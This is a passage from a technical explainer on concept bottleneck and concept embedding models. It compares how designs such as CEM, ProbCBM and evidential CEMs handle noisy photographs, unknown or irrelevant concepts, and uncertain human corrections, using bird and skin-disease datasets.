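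A distorted photograph can also affect the species prediction through the direct energy, however stable the concept vectors are. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues class energy-based CBMs with models whose embeddings change with the input. The concept vectors in energy-based CBMs don't change with the input, but the direct energy lets information from the photograph bypass the concepts in a similar way. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues didn't include energy-based CBMs in their noise tests. Xu and colleagues consider their own results on changed bird backgrounds promising for robustness.

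### What a fixed vector gives up

The table compares five designs. For the first three, it shows accuracy on the 22-concept bird data, both on clean photographs before corrections and on noisy photographs after full correction. The results for the other two designs come from different experiments and aren't directly comparable.

| Design | Same for every input | Varies with the input | What a correction replaces | Familiar data | Shifted data |
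|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | No vectors | Both embeddings | The mixing weight p | 74.4% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM | Global pair | Gated residuals | The mixing weight p | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| ProbCBM | Two learned means | Sampled embedding | The whole embedding | 60.6% | 87.8% |
| V-CEM | Two learned centres | Sampled embedding | The whole embedding | 64.5% on faces (CEM 64.5%) | Responds about as well as a CBM |
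| Energy-based CBM | Both vectors | Concept values, direct energy | The concept's value, then related ones | 81.2% on 112-concept birds (CEM 79.6%) | No noise test |

A fixed negative vector means the same thing on every photograph, but it conveys only the concept's absence to the label predictor. An input-dependent vector can also distinguish grey wings from brown ones, but its meaning is reliable only on photographs like those in training.

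Comparing the fully corrected CEM and ProbCBM gives a rough measure of how this extra detail affects accuracy. On the 22-concept birds, the CEM is 4 points more accurate than ProbCBM on clean photographs and 43 points less accurate on noisy ones. It would be more accurate overall only if fewer than about 9% of the photographs were noisy. On the animals with nine concepts, the CEM is 21 points more accurate on clean images and 40 points less accurate on noisy ones, so the limit rises to about 34%. Input-dependent vectors are a better choice when the concept list leaves out more of what the task needs.

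MixCEM does better than both on these two tasks, with either clean or noisy inputs, which suggests that a concept's vector can be partly fixed and partly dependent on the input. But the fixed part, ḡ⁻, expresses no more than a scalar score can. Any information about how a particular bird lacks white wings has to be in r⁻, and none of the three losses requires r⁻ to describe wings.

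## Telling an absent concept from an unknown or irrelevant one

MixCEM removes a concept's residuals when the concept probability is 0.5, on the assumption that such a prediction is unreliable. But a CEM can give the concept "white wings" the same uncertain probability whether a branch hides the wings, their colour is between white and grey, or annotators disagreed about similar birds. Its probabilities also don't show whether a concept matters for the species in question.

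### What the midpoint leaves out

At p = 0.5, the mixture is the midpoint of the two embeddings:

ĉ = ½(c⁺ + c⁻)

The CEM has no third vector for "unknown", so an uncertain concept always ends up halfway between the vectors for "present" and "absent". In the earlier worked example, this midpoint is (0.9, 0.75), which contributes 0.15 to the species' total.

Both vectors depend on the photograph, so they could in principle encode why the model is unsure. A crow behind a branch would then have a different midpoint from a pale grey bird. But the concept loss doesn't reward this, and the user sees a probability of 0.5 for both birds.

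The midpoint is also a poor way to express uncertainty about a concept. Suppose only two species are possible, and the log-odds in favour of "gull" are 6 if the wings are white and 0 if they aren't. The model would give "gull" a probability of 99.8% in the first case and 50% in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the sensible prediction is the average, about 75%. The midpoint gives log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. An ordinary CBM that passes on probabilities has the same problem.

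One could add a third vector and mix all three:

ĉ = p⁺c⁺ + p⁻c⁻ + p?c?

The three weights would add up to 1, and the label predictor could learn to rely on other concepts when p? is high. But to train this directly, someone would have to label the unknown concepts in each photograph.

### Hidden parts in the bird labels

The people who labelled CUB did record some of this information. They could mark an attribute as not visible, and they gave a rough certainty for each group of attributes. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) lists the certainty options as "guessing", "probably" and "definitely".

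The standard preprocessing, which the CEM experiments also used, takes a majority vote within each species. The final label does not include any "not visible" marks, regardless of how the vote counts them.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* that some photographs have labels for concepts they don't show. Random cropping, a common training technique, creates more of these mismatches. A crop can cut off a gull's white wings while the label for white wings stays at 1.

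In a CEM, the concept loss then pushes p towards 1 for a gull with no visible wings. When RandInt replaces p with the label, the label predictor receives c⁺, which has to help identify the species from only the head and belly. For a crow with hidden wings, the loss pushes p towards 0, and the label predictor receives c⁻, which has to help identify the species from the visible parts alone.

A correction can make a CEM treat a hidden concept as absent. If a birder can't see a gull's wings, Koh and colleagues' rule sets the white-wings concept to 0. This correction would select c⁻, although RandInt always selects c⁺ for white wings on gulls. The CEM would then respond as if the birder had seen wings of another colour.

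Medical data can have the same problem. In their experiments on CheXpert, a set of chest x-rays with 14 labelled findings, Collins and colleagues labelled uncertain findings 0.5 and unknown ones 0, so an x-ray with no information about lung lesions got the same lesion label as one without a lesion.

### Conflict and ignorance in one average

The hierarchical model of Hill and colleagues computes one probability for presence and another for absence, but its averaging formula keeps only their difference:

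p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻) = ½ + ½(p⁺ − p⁻)

| Evidence | p⁺ | p⁻ | p | p⁺ + p⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on both sides | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Weak on both sides | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| For absence only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A bird with white patches on dark wings might produce the first row, and a bird with hidden wings the second. The sum of the two probabilities distinguishes these cases. For a concept with sub-concepts for both its presence and its absence, p⁺ is the probability of the most likely presence sub-concept, and p⁻ is that of the most likely absence sub-concept. Two low values therefore mean that the model has detected neither a form of the concept nor a form of its absence.

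The model could show users both numbers without extra computation, but training doesn't ensure that their sum has this meaning. For a present concept, the loss is −log p, and its derivative is −1/(2p) for p⁺ and +1/(2p) for p⁻. The loss therefore pushes p⁺ up as strongly as it pushes p⁻ down. A hidden wing labeled 1 has the same targets as a visible white wing, a p⁺ of 1 and a p⁻ of 0.

### Separate evidence for each side

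Gao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential Concept Embedding Models*, addressed overconfident concept predictions in the diagnosis of skin disease. Their model generates c⁺ and c⁻ as a CEM does, but then computes two amounts of evidence, α for presence and β for absence:

α = ReLU(u₁·c⁺ + v₁·c⁻ + b₁) + 1

β = ReLU(u₂·c⁺ + v₂·c⁻ + b₂) + 1

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, so α and β are always at least 1. Each depends on both embeddings, so c⁻ still doesn't have to indicate absence by itself.

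Together, α and β define a Beta distribution, a distribution over possible values of the concept probability that gets narrower as the evidence grows. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the weight on c⁺ in the mixture. The model's uncertainty is 2/(α + β). The rest is split into belief, (α − 1)/(α + β), and disbelief, (β − 1)/(α + β). Some invented values show how these numbers separate the cases:

| Case | α | β | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Weight on c⁺ |
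|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conflicting evidence | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Clear absence | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A doctor who sees the uncertainty can distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. But the label predictor receives only the mixture of the concept's two vectors, which is their midpoint in both cases.

The concept loss also makes the conflicting state unlikely. For a present concept it is

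ψ(α + β) − ψ(α) + log β − (β − 1)/β

where ψ is the digamma function. The first two terms are the average of −log p over the Beta distribution, and the other two penalise evidence for absence. For an absent concept, α and β swap places. Now suppose that many images look alike to the model and that half of them have the label 1. The average loss is then 1.00 with no evidence (α = β = 1) and 2.12 with strong conflicting evidence (α = β = 10). It is lowest, at about 0.95, when α and β are both about 1.3, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.75. Even thousands of images with disputed labels would therefore leave the model close to "no evidence". It can represent disagreement separately from ignorance, but its concept loss discourages it from doing so.

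Gao and colleagues tested the model on clinical photographs, 3,218 of which dermatologists had labeled with concepts. They used 22 concepts and three diagnostic categories, and trained each model three times.

| Model | Concept AUC | Diagnosis AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| CEM | 71.0% | 78.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Evidential CEM | 80.5% | 77.3% |

The evidential model predicted concepts much better than the CEM, but its diagnoses were no better. When the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first, the diagnosis AUC rose faster than when they corrected concepts in random order. They didn't compare this with first correcting the concepts with probabilities closest to 0.5, which any CEM allows, so the result doesn't show that a separate uncertainty estimate was needed.

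The uncertainty also helped find unreliable labels. In another experiment, a network trained on skin images and medical text supplied the concept labels as probabilities. The researchers flagged concepts with an uncertainty of at least 0.6 and corrected their labels using 50 positive and 50 negative examples per concept. The concept AUC rose from 72.9% to 78.6%.

However, the meaning of evidence scores depends on the model. *PROVE* (2026) describes a model that finds the part of an image matching a phrase and also computes α and β. Training pulls both towards 1 when nothing in the image matches, so a low total of α and β indicates absence in that model but ignorance in the evidential CEM.

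### Newer evidential models

*Evidential Copula Concept Embedding Models* (Qiu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) also gives each concept a Beta distribution, and links the distributions with a Gaussian copula, which models how the concepts vary together. If grey breasts and grey bodies usually occur together, a clear view of a grey breast can raise the probability of a grey body. The model's lead over a competing CBM on the birds grew from 3.08% to 57.24% as concepts became sparser.

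The copula can improve a prediction about a hidden part by replacing "unknown" with an inference from the visible parts. But a birder who sees a probability of 0.84 for a grey body can't tell whether the model detected the colour or inferred it.

The uncertainty of each concept may not help her either. The concept terms of the loss reward agreement with the label and penalise distance from the Beta distribution with α = β = 1. Suppose that a fraction t of similar-looking photographs have the concept, and that the penalty has weight w. On their own, these terms are lowest at

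α = 1 + t/w and β = 1 + (1 − t)/w.

The sum is 2 + 1/w for every value of t, so the loss favours the same total evidence for clearly white wings, clearly grey wings and wings that annotators disagree about. Only the species loss or imperfect training can make the totals differ.

*ReCBM* (2026) computes a probability and an uncertainty for each concept and uses the uncertainty to control how much related concepts may change the probability. The label predictor then receives only the revised probabilities. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (2022) lets a CBM abstain from predicting a concept, which at least gives the user a separate "don't know" answer.

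### Distances to two anchors

The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) gives an uncertain concept more room. As explained earlier, Kim and colleagues learn one fixed vector for presence, z⁺, and another for absence, z⁻, which they call anchors. The model places the photograph's own embedding z in the same space and compares the distances:

p = σ(a(‖z − z⁻‖ − ‖z − z⁺‖))

Here a is a learned positive number. The closer z is to z⁺ compared with z⁻, the higher the probability.

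If the anchors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), embeddings at (0, 0) and (0, 5) both give a probability of 0.5, but the first lies between the anchors and the second is far from both. The label predictor receives the embedding z itself, so it can respond to the two differently. In a CEM, by contrast, an embedding with p = 0.5 is always the midpoint of its own positive and negative embeddings.

ProbCBM also draws z from a normal distribution and measures uncertainty by how widely the distribution spreads. During training, a penalty pulls every distribution towards a standard normal (mean 0, variance 1). If a photograph provides little evidence about a concept, its distribution should therefore stay wide and close to zero, which is fairly close to representing "unknown". The model averages its species predictions over several samples, so if the spread reaches both anchors, the average reflects the uncertainty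 better than a prediction from a single midpoint does.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. According to *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026), ProbCBM's uncertainty on birds and animals rises when something hides the relevant part, and higher uncertainty correlates with lower accuracy. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that ProbCBM often gives low uncertainty to visually unclear concepts. This is based on a few randomly chosen images, and the paper compares ProbCBM with its own method.

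Both findings could be right, because the uncertainty reflects how well the model can predict the label rather than how visible the wings are. If the head is enough to identify a gull, the model can be confident that the wings are white even when they are outside the picture, and training on species-level labels encourages this.

### When the person is unsure

A birder may also be unsure whether a bird has white wings. The CEM's mixing formula accepts any value between 0 and 1, so she can enter 0.7 if she is fairly confident that it does. Collins and colleagues tested how CBMs and CEMs respond to uncertain answers. When the models had learned only from definite labels, even a little simulated uncertainty made corrections much less effective. Training on softened concept labels restored some of the benefit, but labels that were too soft made the models worse.

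The formula shows one way in which an honest answer can do harm. In the worked example, the model gives white wings a probability of 0.1. If the birder can't see the wings and enters 0.5, the species' total changes by

(0.5 − 0.1) × 2.7 = 1.08.

She meant that she didn't know, but the CEM treats her answer as evidence for white wings. Entering 0.5 for each of six possible wing colours would be worse, because the probabilities would add up to 3 even though only one colour can be the main one. To add no information, she has to leave the model's prediction unchanged.

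The rough certainty marks in CUB don't correspond to specific probabilities. Collins and colleagues tried several probabilities for "probably", and the choice sometimes changed species accuracy dramatically. Corrections were also much less useful when they spread an annotator's doubt over every option, including those she had ruled out. For example, she may hesitate between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak while being certain that it isn't rounded.

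They therefore collected more detailed answers from 89 people, who each labelled all 28 groups of concepts for two birds. Participants chose the options they found plausible and dragged bars to set their probabilities. If the bird's back was out of view, for example, they could spread the probability over several colours. The dataset, CUB-S, has 4,984 answers. About half of the photographs were ones the tested models had consistently got wrong, so the dataset is harder than an ordinary sample.

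CEMs handled these answers poorly. Corrections fixed some species predictions but introduced errors in others, even when Skyline, which has access to the correct species, chose the concepts. Part of the problem was that participants tended to underestimate the probability of unlikely options and overestimate that of likely ones. Models trained on CUB's certainty marks did better but still had difficulty.

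### Concepts that make no difference

A concept can also be clearly present or absent and still be irrelevant. In a CEM, it has no effect on a species' total if w·(c⁺ − c⁻) is zero. In the worked example, c⁺ − c⁻ is (2.2, −0.5), so this happens for a species with weights (0.5, 2.2). White wings then contribute 2.1 to that species' total whether they are present or absent. A list of contributions would make the concept look important, while a list of probabilities would give only its probability, 0.1. The birder would have to switch the concept and see that the total doesn't change to discover that it is irrelevant to that total.

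The Deep Concept Reasoner, which Barbiero and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes relevance part of the explanation. It uses the concept embeddings to build a logical rule for each class. A relevance function determines whether a concept enters the rule, and a polarity function determines whether it enters as itself or with a "not". An invented example is

crow if black wings and not white wings.

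A simple way to evaluate such a rule with probabilities is to give each concept the value max(1 − r, m), where r is the concept's relevance and m is its probability p, or 1 − p if the rule negates it. The rule's truth value is the lowest of these values.

| Concept | Probability | Relevance | Polarity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.95 | 1 | As itself | 0.95 |
| White wings | 0.05 | 1 | Negated | 0.95 |
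| Forked tail | 0.5 | 0 | – | 1 |

The rule has a value of 0.95. The tail prediction is uncertain, but this doesn't affect the value because the tail isn't part of the rule. If the probability of white wings were 0.5, the rule's value would fall to 0.5. The rule therefore separates an irrelevant concept from a relevant but uncertain one, although the 0.5 doesn't show the reason for the uncertainty.

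A CEM would give the birder only the three probabilities, which don't show whether the absence of white wings counted for "crow", against it or not at all. The rule shows that it counted for "crow".

But she also needs to know why the model chose that rule. The embeddings determine both relevance and polarity, and they can contain information about the species. If they already identify the bird as a crow, the model could use "not white wings" as its rule for crows and "white wings" as its rule for ravens, even though neither species has white wings. The crow rule would be true and the raven rule false, so the prediction would be right, but neither rule would show that it depended on the species information in the embeddings. She could detect this by comparing the rules across many photographs, because the raven rule would change to "not white wings" whenever the bird was a raven.
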